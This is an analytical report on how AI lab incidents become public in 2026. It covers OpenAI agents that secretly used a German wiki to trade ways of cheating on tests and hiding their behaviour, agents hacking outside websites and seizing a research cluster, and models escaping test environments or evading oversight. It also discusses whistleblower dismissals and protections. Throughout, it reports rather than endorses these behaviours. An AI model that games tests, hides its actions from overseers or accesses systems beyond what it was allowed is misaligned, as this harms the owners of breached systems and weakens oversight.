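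Critics thought these terms made the investigation too dependent on OpenAI. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who said METR's access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion". Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry that begins after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. That seems too harsh, given the transcripts METR received and the return visits. But Platformer points out that OpenAI admitted the investigators voluntarily and had no legal duty to publish this much detail. Employees who help outside investigators also depend on the company's goodwill. One of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired on 1 October had been a contact for an evaluator on this case, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*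 (Koch, 2026).

### The German wiki

METR published its findings on 26 August. Nine days later, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had used another message board, this one on a third party's website.

DseWiki is a largely dormant German site for programmers that anyone can edit. For about two months from May, agents used it to exchange ways of cheating on tests and hiding their behaviour. The site's moderator, who was deleting pages in June, was probably the first person to notice something wrong. One agent responded by telling the others where to find a backup page. The moderator may have taken the pages for ordinary spam, and the deletions led to no public report.

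Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, found the pages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody had tipped them off. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents and gave their report to Reuters, which published a story on 4 September. Geo News reprinted the story as *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026).

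The researchers had several reasons for blaming OpenAI:

- The agents worked faster than people can, on technical questions like those in AI companies' tests.
- About half used names that suggested a connection, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- Visitors whom the researchers linked to OpenAI had come to the site repeatedly.

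Each of the first three reasons is weak on its own, since anyone can choose a name and Microsoft's cloud has many customers. The visits are better evidence, especially because Nolan reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had been there. According to Reuters, however, the employees visited after the episode, which would make the visits look more like an inquiry than a shutdown. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the story appeared, which settled the attribution.

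The visits also suggested that OpenAI knew. Since the agents had started in May and continued for about two months, the visits that preceded the shutdown probably took place in July. People who spoke to Reuters described who inside the company had understood the activity and what they decided to do about it, which server logs could not show. Two said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four said that some investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of agent activity, but that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

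Reuters called these sources "people familiar with the matter", a phrase that could include contractors or former staff. Nolan describes them as OpenAI employees and says executives pressed them to keep quiet. The core of their story has some independent support, because OpenAI appears from the logs to have visited the site, but they are the only source for the argument inside the company.

### What OpenAI denied

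Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen, and that both Reuters and the researchers had refused to share it. This was a fair reason not to respond to the researchers' findings, but OpenAI could still have said what it already knew without seeing the report.

OpenAI denied one allegation outright: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." That denial covers only the legal team, whereas Reuters' sources had said that several people, only some of them lawyers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI also said that the wiki had no connection with the Hugging Face attack and so did not belong in a report on the attack, that the company had acted in good faith, and that the agents' tampering with the site did not amount to attempted hacking.

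In a statement on X after the story appeared, OpenAI called the wiki an instance of misalignment, meaning that a model had not followed human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents and promised to publish a framework. It did not say when it learned of the wiki. If the sources were wrong about the weeks of silence, OpenAI could have refuted them by giving that date, so the omission makes their account more credible.

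The European Commission may be able to supply the date. It confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models have 15 days to report serious incidents and two days to report the most serious ones. The report would prove that OpenAI knew before Reuters published only if it was filed before 4 September. The Commission was also investigating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026).

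American officials had less information. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer. No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki.

Stan argues that OpenAI disclosed types of risk but withheld specific incidents. In the same week as the Reuters story, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its new model, Astra, sometimes tried to evade oversight. This argument is persuasive, but Stan's claim that no monitoring system caught the agents on the wiki is harder to establish, because somebody at OpenAI found out about them well before Von Arx and Byrd did, and the company has not explained how.

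### Volunteers and website owners

Within hours of the researchers publishing their data, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave it to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases that the agents on DseWiki had used. He belonged to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

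Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the volunteers could read what agents had posted but usually could not tell who was running them. Much of their work lacked independent confirmation. A Reuters follow-up carried by Euronext reports that the original researchers added ten sites to their report and that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18 previously undisclosed sites. These lists may well overlap, so adding them together could overstate the total. By 10 September OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

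On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, emphasises that the affected organisation discovered the activity and that OpenAI had not reported it. Wikimedia has engineers who must find out why its servers are busy, whereas the owner of a dormant wiki has little reason to study the site's traffic.

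### Incidents that companies and official testers disclosed

In late September several more OpenAI incidents became public within days. Agents had breached an Australian government website, tried to hack other sites, including some US government sites, and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) credits a mixture of OpenAI, unnamed sources, Reuters and the *New York Times* for these reports, so the credit is hard to divide. The table tentatively credits OpenAI with noticing the incidents because it was reviewing its agents' past activity at the time. Sam Altman admitted that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

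Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. All three companies' agents had reached other organisations' computers, so the victims could in principle have told the public first, as Hugging Face did.

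The Hugging Face attack came before these disclosures and probably encouraged them. Once one company had admitted such an incident, others had a reason to search their own records and could expect less embarrassment if they found something. They also had to consider that a victim might disclose an incident before they did. The same companies would probably have disclosed less in a quieter year.

A government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed another case. During a test it ran in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published its investigation in October. Because it had run the test, it was disclosing its own incident as well as the model's behaviour.

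The Tumbler Ridge case involved a ChatGPT user rather than agents. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user who had described violence involving guns. Some employees wanted to tell the Canadian police, but the company decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold for doing so. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported on the employees' earlier debate, citing people familiar with it, and OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account. Police investigating the shooting could have obtained the conversations from OpenAI without an insider's help, but they might not have learned that employees had argued about whether to warn them.

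### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. The figure came from unnamed sources and covered any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. It included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites, improvised message boards and attempts to avoid monitoring. It also included failed attempts. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the companies, and many were not public.

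The total therefore mixes very different things. Some of it came from adversarial tests, in which the company gives a model an opportunity or a reason to misbehave so that it can correct the fault before release. A failure in such a test is more like a crash in a car manufacturer's safety test than a road accident. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs of an experiment where it could not complete the task any other way. Anthropic had published that rate itself.

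Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare misbehaviour can add up to many incidents. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, 10,000 incidents would require about 670,000 runs. That is plausible for a large company, but the rate comes from an experiment designed to elicit misbehaviour, and it may be much lower in ordinary use. Without knowing the number of runs and the conditions in each, readers can infer little from the total about how often models misbehave.

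Mills also does not explain how the sources counted incidents. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent that took part, and the German wiki could count as one or as more than 15,000, one for each edit. The figure is reasonable evidence that the companies had far more episodes to examine than they had announced, but it can't be compared with the twelve rows in the table.

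According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and non-public information. The four companies had therefore allowed an outside group to publish evidence of misbehaviour two months before the Hugging Face attack, though they had chosen what to share.

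### What outsiders and insiders contributed

In four of the table's twelve rows, people outside the companies and government were the first to tell the public: Hugging Face, the researchers who found the German wiki, the volunteers and Wikimedia. In three other rows, the public learned of the incidents mainly from the companies' own disclosures or confirmations; in three, from a mixture of OpenAI, unnamed sources and the press; in one, from an official tester; and in one, from unnamed sources alone. The count is rough because one row contains four Anthropic cases and another contains at least a dozen websites. Several of the judgments about who told the public are also inferences.

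Every event that outsiders discovered had left traces on a computer or website that the AI company did not control, which is the first condition for external detection. But outsiders did not discover every event that left such traces. Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's agents also entered other organisations' systems, and the companies appear to have recognised those incidents themselves. Outsiders also had much more trouble attributing events than discovering them, as the volunteers' unclaimed websites show. On one reading of the record, insiders supplied the evidence of delay and scale.

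Insiders were most important for showing that companies had delayed telling the public. Unnamed sources provided this evidence for the German wiki and the Tumbler Ridge account, the only two cases in the table where someone showed that a company had known about the matter itself and not told the public. In the wiki case, there was also evidence from outsiders, who had found OpenAI's visits in the server logs. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI itself disclosed that it had missed warnings, after the victim's announcement had forced it to explain itself.

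The evidence on scale came from more varied sources. Unnamed sources gave Axios the largest and least precise figure, "tens of thousands". The best numbers came from METR, which had OpenAI's permission, and from the researchers who counted edits on a public website, because both had records they could count. An employee who wanted to give a more precise figure than Axios's would have to reveal how many runs the company had carried out and what it was testing, and confidentiality agreements cover that kind of detail.

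Some of the same agents' activity stayed within OpenAI's systems. On 19 July, agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers, an intrusion comparable in some ways to the one at Hugging Face. It had no outside victim who could announce it, and METR's terms excluded it. The public learned of it in August, when OpenAI described it while explaining the attack that Hugging Face had already made public. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI, the company could have said nothing, and outsiders would then have learned of the attack only if an employee disclosed it.

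## Retaliation against AI lab staff and the laws that protect them

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it. Wang helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. Dealing with outsiders was part of Korbak's and Balesni's jobs, so the dispute is partly about what distinguishes that work from leaking.

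### The two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI told reporters that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The *Journal* reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI later said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what anyone had shared (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

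The three researchers gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly, "Talking to METR was my job." Koch reports that Balesni, who had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models' reasoning readable, said he heard that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI itself did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

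On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and said the article had undermined their work. They wrote that Wang's access to the executive's inbox dated from a recruiting task, that she had asked the IT department to remove it but it had not, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes. They mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they said nobody had raised with them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

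OpenAI says that its policies were clear, while the letter says that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Both could be true, because a general rule against sharing confidential material may have been clear even if it was much less clear how the rule applied to an evaluator in OpenAI's own offices. The letter's wording also doesn't rule out a breach. It says that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies as they then stood, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. OpenAI may have disagreed with Balesni about which details were sensitive.

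OpenAI's account is less detailed. It gave one explanation for three people, although Wang's case, as she tells it, was about an inbox and not an outside organisation. The dated policies, the messages to METR and the email system's logs would settle much of the dispute, and OpenAI holds nearly all of them. A company may have good reasons not to publish a personnel investigation, including the risk of a lawsuit. It is also unknown whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. If they did, that would be some of the best evidence of retaliation.

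The timing of the dismissals drew attention because on 12 September Sam Altman had called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea, and on 29 September OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers, think the dismissals contradict those promises. That doesn't quite follow, because a company can welcome evaluators and still control which employee gives them what. Even so, staff who can't tell which rule their colleagues broke will probably avoid outside evaluators altogether. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty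 House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said he had received a formal warning for sending the board his security memo, and that the company questioned him about his team's loyalty before dismissing him, according to the summary in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

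In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Tech Policy Press says that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. An employer can often find another reason for a dismissal, and that reason is sometimes the true one.

### How companies look for leakers

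Investigators usually begin by finding out who had access to the leaked information. In February 2026 *The Information* reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that could read the company's internal messages, email and documents. According to AIWI, staff gave it a news article, and it compared the text with internal files to find out who had had access to the information. The report relied on one unnamed source.

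Suppose an article contains two secrets. The first was in a document that 300 employees could open and the second was in one that 40 could open, but only 12 people could open both. Narrowing 300 suspects to 12 greatly helps an investigator. But if there was one leaker, at least 11 of the 12 are innocent, and all 12 are innocent if the leaker heard the secrets in conversation. Access alone is therefore poor grounds for dismissing anyone. A company could also use the same tool on a regulator's letter to look for the employee who prompted it.

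An older method is to mark each copy of a document. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once identified a leaker by sending staff what looked like the same email, but with a different pattern of single and double spaces between sentences for each recipient. Ten such gaps produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, distinguishable copies. This is better evidence than a list of people with access because it traces the leak to one copy, although someone other than the recipient may have seen that copy. A reporter can defeat the method by paraphrasing, but readers then lose the exact words that make a document convincing.

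Companies also publicize dismissals for leaking. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees and expected to dismiss more. Such announcements presumably deter people who were never under suspicion, including some with a real danger to report.

### Why employers want confidentiality

Employers object to leaks for reasons besides trade secrets. The records of a break-in can include the victim's passwords and descriptions of unrepaired security holes. An executive's inbox holds complaints about named colleagues. Evaluators and safety groups often work with several competing labs, so a document they receive informally may help a rival lab, even if everybody acts in good faith.

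Confidentiality also makes outside scrutiny possible. OpenAI let METR's investigators read transcripts and reasoning that it would not have published. Companies will probably offer less access if they can't stop employees from sharing more than the company agreed to. This argument is strongest for rules that are written down and enforced consistently, and does little to justify a rule that employees learn about only when they are dismissed for breaking it.

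Lawyers who advise employers also recommend caution. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, tells companies to investigate even vague complaints promptly, because frustrated employees are more likely to take their concerns outside the company. It suggests explaining costs and risks that a worried employee may not know about. It also advises companies to consider involving lawyers before they cut off system access for someone who has raised a possible breach of the law.

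### What the laws cover

The exit contracts and open letters of 2024 led to proposals for laws that protect people who report dangers as well as crimes. The table covers California, New York, the European Union and the US Congress. New York has two rows because the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI safety, does not protect whistleblowers. An early draft did, but legislators removed that protection, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

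| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court order against retaliation, lawyers' fees | In force since 1 January 2026 |
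| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | – | – | – | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Present and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, trainees, job applicants and others | A breach of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The organisation or an authority; the public under certain conditions | Compensation and interim relief through national courts | Applies to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 |
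| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Present and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | A proposal; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the danger that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. However, the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates.

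The law helps employees when a company gives another reason for dismissing them, because they don't have to disprove that reason. The employee has to show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

Korbak and Balesni may well have been covered employees under SB 53, since both worked on risks from advanced models. But METR isn't on the act's list of people they may report to. If OpenAI dismissed them only for what they told METR, this part of the act probably did not protect them. They would have a better claim if they could show that the company punished them for raising concerns with managers. Otherwise, California employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason.

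The European rules are the only ones in the table that expressly protect some disclosures to the public. They protect a person who first reported to an authority that then failed to take appropriate action, normally within three months. They also protect a person who goes public immediately, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. The employer then has to prove that any punishment had nothing to do with the disclosure. National courts apply these rules, so they are most useful to people who work in Europe and may not help an engineer in San Francisco.

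Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025. It would cover workers nationwide and stop companies from using contracts to remove its protections, including by forcing disputes into private arbitration. In August 2026, campaigners writing in Tech Policy Press were still asking Congress to broaden the proposals.

### A contractor tells a journalist

Suppose a contractor tests models for a frontier lab. An agent gets past two of the three barriers around its test environment before the third stops it. The lab repairs the first two and tells nobody. No rule requires it to disclose the incident. The contractor thinks the public should know and tells a journalist about it, and the lab ends the contract.

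| Law | Does it cover a contractor? | Does it cover a lawful near-miss? | Does it cover telling a journalist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Only if the danger could be catastrophic | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes, if the danger was substantial and specific | No |
| EU directive | Yes | Usually not, without a suspected breach | Sometimes |
| Federal bill | Yes | Possibly, if the company responded badly | No |

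The contractor loses under all four. The European rules don't protect the contractor because the company broke no law, although they could protect one who reasonably but wrongly believed that it had. The other three don't cover disclosures to a journalist. The RAISE Act does not change this by itself, but once it takes effect it will require developers to report certain serious incidents. Hiding one could then break the law, and a worker could report that under section 740.

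Reporting to someone else would have brought more legal protection. In New York, the contractor would have had a reasonable claim after going to a supervisor and then to a public body. In California, an employee on the safety team could have told the attorney general with legal protection if the possible harm was large enough. Neither report would necessarily have reached the public. Legislators have mostly protected people who report to officials, who can check the information and keep it confidential. Newspapers still have to rely on sources willing to risk retaliation.

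### Whether protections and rewards improve reports

None of these AI laws pays people for reporting. An AI lab employee who wants a reward has to bring the concern under another law, usually one on fraud. The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. It would have to collect between about $7 million and $20 million for an award to match the roughly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. Debevoise reports that the SEC awarded $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep decline, and that it has given less priority to cases against companies that impede reports.

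Rewards seem to produce more reports. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied lawsuits that whistleblowers brought over fraud against the government. With stronger financial incentives, people filed more suits, and a larger share ended in settlements or gained the government's support. Those shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted weak claims. Employees also revealed a high share of frauds in American health care, where the law pays them for reporting, but this is suggestive at most because health care differs from other industries in other ways.

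The number of reports can be misleading, though. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI regulator with a small technical staff could miss a serious warning among that many tips. Rewards can also lead employees to report to the government instead of the company. The Justice Department's reward programme pays only for information the government does not already have, so an employee has a reason to go there first, as Debevoise points out. This would be slower than telling managers about a fault they could fix in an afternoon.

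Protection can encourage reporting even without a reward. In another 2021 study, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety after states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce the cost of losing a job. This may be the more relevant result for AI labs, where most of the dangers staff describe involve no fraud and no fine that could fund a reward.

### What happens to whistleblowers' careers

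In the corporate fraud cases studied by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 82 per cent of the employees whose names became public said that they had been dismissed, had left under pressure or had seen their duties significantly changed. By contrast, in a 2010 survey of American federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced threats or reprisals. The first sample consists of people who exposed large frauds in public, while the second includes people who made routine internal reports. An AI researcher who gives a newspaper details of a hidden incident is closer to the first group.

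A legal right to sue does not guarantee a remedy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that in the Act's first three years only 3.6 per cent of those who complained of retaliation won at the initial stage, partly because officials read the law narrowly. Congress has since widened the law and given employees more time to complain, so the rate does not predict how complaints under SB 53 will fare, but it is a reason to wait for the first decisions before assuming that the new law works.

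Well-known AI researchers may recover more easily than most workers. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund after OpenAI dismissed him, and Kokotajlo now runs a forecasting organisation. Both had rare skills and left during a boom. The workers who label data and review chatbots' output are easier to replace and rarely have equity or a public reputation. Dozens of them told reporters about abusive material produced by xAI's Grok, and SB 53 would not protect any who worked as contractors.

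## How likely it is that someone inside will speak

An employee who speaks out risks losing their job and perhaps being sued. A company that wants to hide something needs everyone who knows about it to stay silent, so its chances of success depend largely on how many people know and how long they have to keep quiet.

Suppose *N* people know about an incident, and each has the same probability *p* of disclosing it in any one year, whatever the others do. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* stay silent for *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*), so the chance of at least one disclosure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

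If *p* is 0.1 per cent, a value invented for illustration, each person has a one in a thousand chance of speaking each year. The chance of disclosure within two years is then about 63 per cent if 500 people know, and about 4 per cent if 20 do. Only the total number of person-years matters, so the chance is the same for 100 people over ten years as for 500 people over two.

### Grimes's estimate

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate *p* from three real secrets. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet.

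| Secret | People counted | Years hidden | Estimated *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unreliable forensic work at the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for *p*. He deliberately overcounted the people who knew, using the NSA's entire staff for PRISM, for instance. Spreading one disclosure over more people lowers the estimated chance that any one of them will speak, so he treats his results as lower limits.

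Grimes's lowest estimate of *p* gives a 0.4 per cent chance of disclosure for 500 people over two years, and his highest gives about 22 per cent. The invented 0.1 per cent is about four times his highest estimate of *p*. Grimes concludes that conspiracies of a thousand people or more soon become untenable. But by his own calculation with the lowest *p*, a conspiracy of 1,257 people has only a 5 per cent risk of exposure over ten years.

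His formula also differs slightly from the simple one. He calculates the chance that at least one person speaks in a year, then treats it as the yearly rate of exposure. The two formulas agree when *p* × *N* is small. But a probability can't exceed 1, so his rate can't exceed one exposure a year, however many people know. For the 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, he finds that exposure would be 95 per cent likely within 3.7 years, compared with 1.8 years under the simple formula.

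Five weeks after publication, Grimes had to correct a more serious mistake. He had multiplied the rate by time even for groups that shrink as their members die, so his curves for those groups rose and then fell, although the chance that a secret has already come out can't fall. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the changing risk over time. For a one-off event, it raises the number of people needed for a 5 per cent risk of exposure over ten years from about 650 to 1,328. His main conclusions survived because they assumed a group of constant size. One critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) complained that, without the faulty parts, the paper was just a standard probability curve with unsupportable numbers.

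### Problems with the numbers

The numbers are the bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, and that nobody can count the secrets that didn't. Grimes accepts that this could make his *p* too high, but thinks he more than offset it by overestimating how many people were involved.

Assumptions that support either side are easy to find. If only 300 of the NSA's 30,000 staff knew enough to expose PRISM, *p* for those 300 was a hundred times higher than Grimes's figure. But if nine other programmes of the same size stayed hidden for the same six years, there was only one disclosure in 1.8 million person-years, and *p* was about a seventh of his figure.

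If Grimes inflated every head count by the same factor, his result would not change, because it depends on *p* × *N*. Hagen doubts that the factor was the same. Employers divide secrets among their staff, and many people can work on a hidden programme without learning its purpose. Hagen suggests that a few hundred people might have been enough to fake a moon landing, far fewer than NASA's whole workforce.

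Grimes also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Mark Klein and William Binney had both described NSA surveillance before Edward Snowden did, and the programmes continued. A group of Black professionals that included Bill Jenkins, a US Public Health Service employee, sent an editorial against the Tuskegee study to two national newspapers, but nothing happened. The study's results had also appeared in medical journals. A more realistic model would multiply *p* by the chance that a disclosure is noticed and believed. If only one disclosure in five were, the 63 per cent chance for 500 people would drop to 18 per cent.

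Colleagues also influence one another. They work under the same contracts and see what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that in half of all companies each employee speaks with a yearly probability of 0.2 per cent, while in the other half fear or loyalty keeps everybody silent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of disclosure among 500 people over two years is 43 per cent instead of 63. For 20 people it hardly changes, so shared silence mainly reduces the chance of disclosure in large groups.

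### Secrets that thousands of people kept

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, employed about 9,000 people in early 1945. The British public learned little about its work until the mid-1970s. If each employee had a 0.1 per cent chance (*p*) of disclosing the secret in any given year, the expected number of disclosures over 29 years would be about 260, compared with about one at Grimes's lowest value of *p*.

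Many of the staff at Bletchley knew only their own part of the work, and most presumably thought the secrecy was right. A person who believes an employer is hiding something harmful has a much stronger reason to talk. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, did disclose its secrets, but he gave them to the Soviet Union, which had no reason to publish them.

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons network, existed for about 16 years before its first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, left. He put its staff at 25,000, but a later estimate is 30,000 to 40,000. If it had 35,000 staff and all of them count as knowing the secret, that is one disclosure in 560,000 person-years, so *p* was about 0.00018 per cent. But at its virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees had official clearance to know that the weapons were for attack. If the proportion was the same elsewhere, about 250 people in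 the network had that clearance, and *p* for them was about 0.025 per cent. One defection is very weak evidence for either figure. The two figures differ only in who counts as knowing, which the formula doesn't determine.

### When AI does more of the work

Fewer people may know about an incident at a frontier AI lab that automates its research. Suppose that 500 employees once ran and checked a set of experiments, and that 20 now supervise AI agents doing the same work. If *p*, each person's chance of speaking in a given year, is 0.1 per cent, the chance of disclosure within two years falls from 63 to 4 per cent. Each of the 20 would have to be about 25 times as likely to speak to restore the original chance.

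Senior staff could well be less willing to speak. They tend to have more equity to lose, and a leaker is easier to identify among only 20 suspects. But each of them may know more of the story and have better records to support it, so a disclosure from one of them would be more convincing.

Some of the 20 may not know about the incident. *AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay on reporting by AI systems inside AI companies, argues that automation may leave employees knowing too little about the day-to-day work to recognise misconduct. For example, an agent optimising a training system might find that somebody has turned off security alerts and given an outside account access to unreleased models, while the engineer who assigned the task would see only that training had become faster. This raises the question of whether agents that see such evidence could report it.

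### Whether AI systems report what they find

The attack on Hugging Face provides the best evidence from a real incident. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human to hacking, cheating or other unwanted activity by other agents. It found between three and six, and none of them alerted one. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, though they had not looked for one. Others posted about it on the agents' own message board. One agent asked the board for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

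METR used an AI classifier for this search and could have missed cases. The result is still striking because agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Ethical objections occasionally stopped an action but did not lead to a report.

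None of the 1,300 transcripts contained a report. If the agents had decided independently, this would suggest that fewer than about one agent in 430 would report such an attack. But the agents were copies of a few models, and many of them read the same messages, so their decisions were not independent. A thousand copies of one model are less likely than a thousand employees to include one who speaks up, because whatever keeps one copy quiet will probably keep the others quiet too.

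An instruction to report can make an AI model much more likely to speak. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated office tasks in which the models came across messages meant for another AI. Some of the messages asked for harm, such as cancelling a booking and hiding the change. In 128 sessions where a harmful message was in plain text and the models had no instruction to report it, they told the user 16 times that it was meant for another AI. With the instruction, they did so in 127 of 128 sessions.

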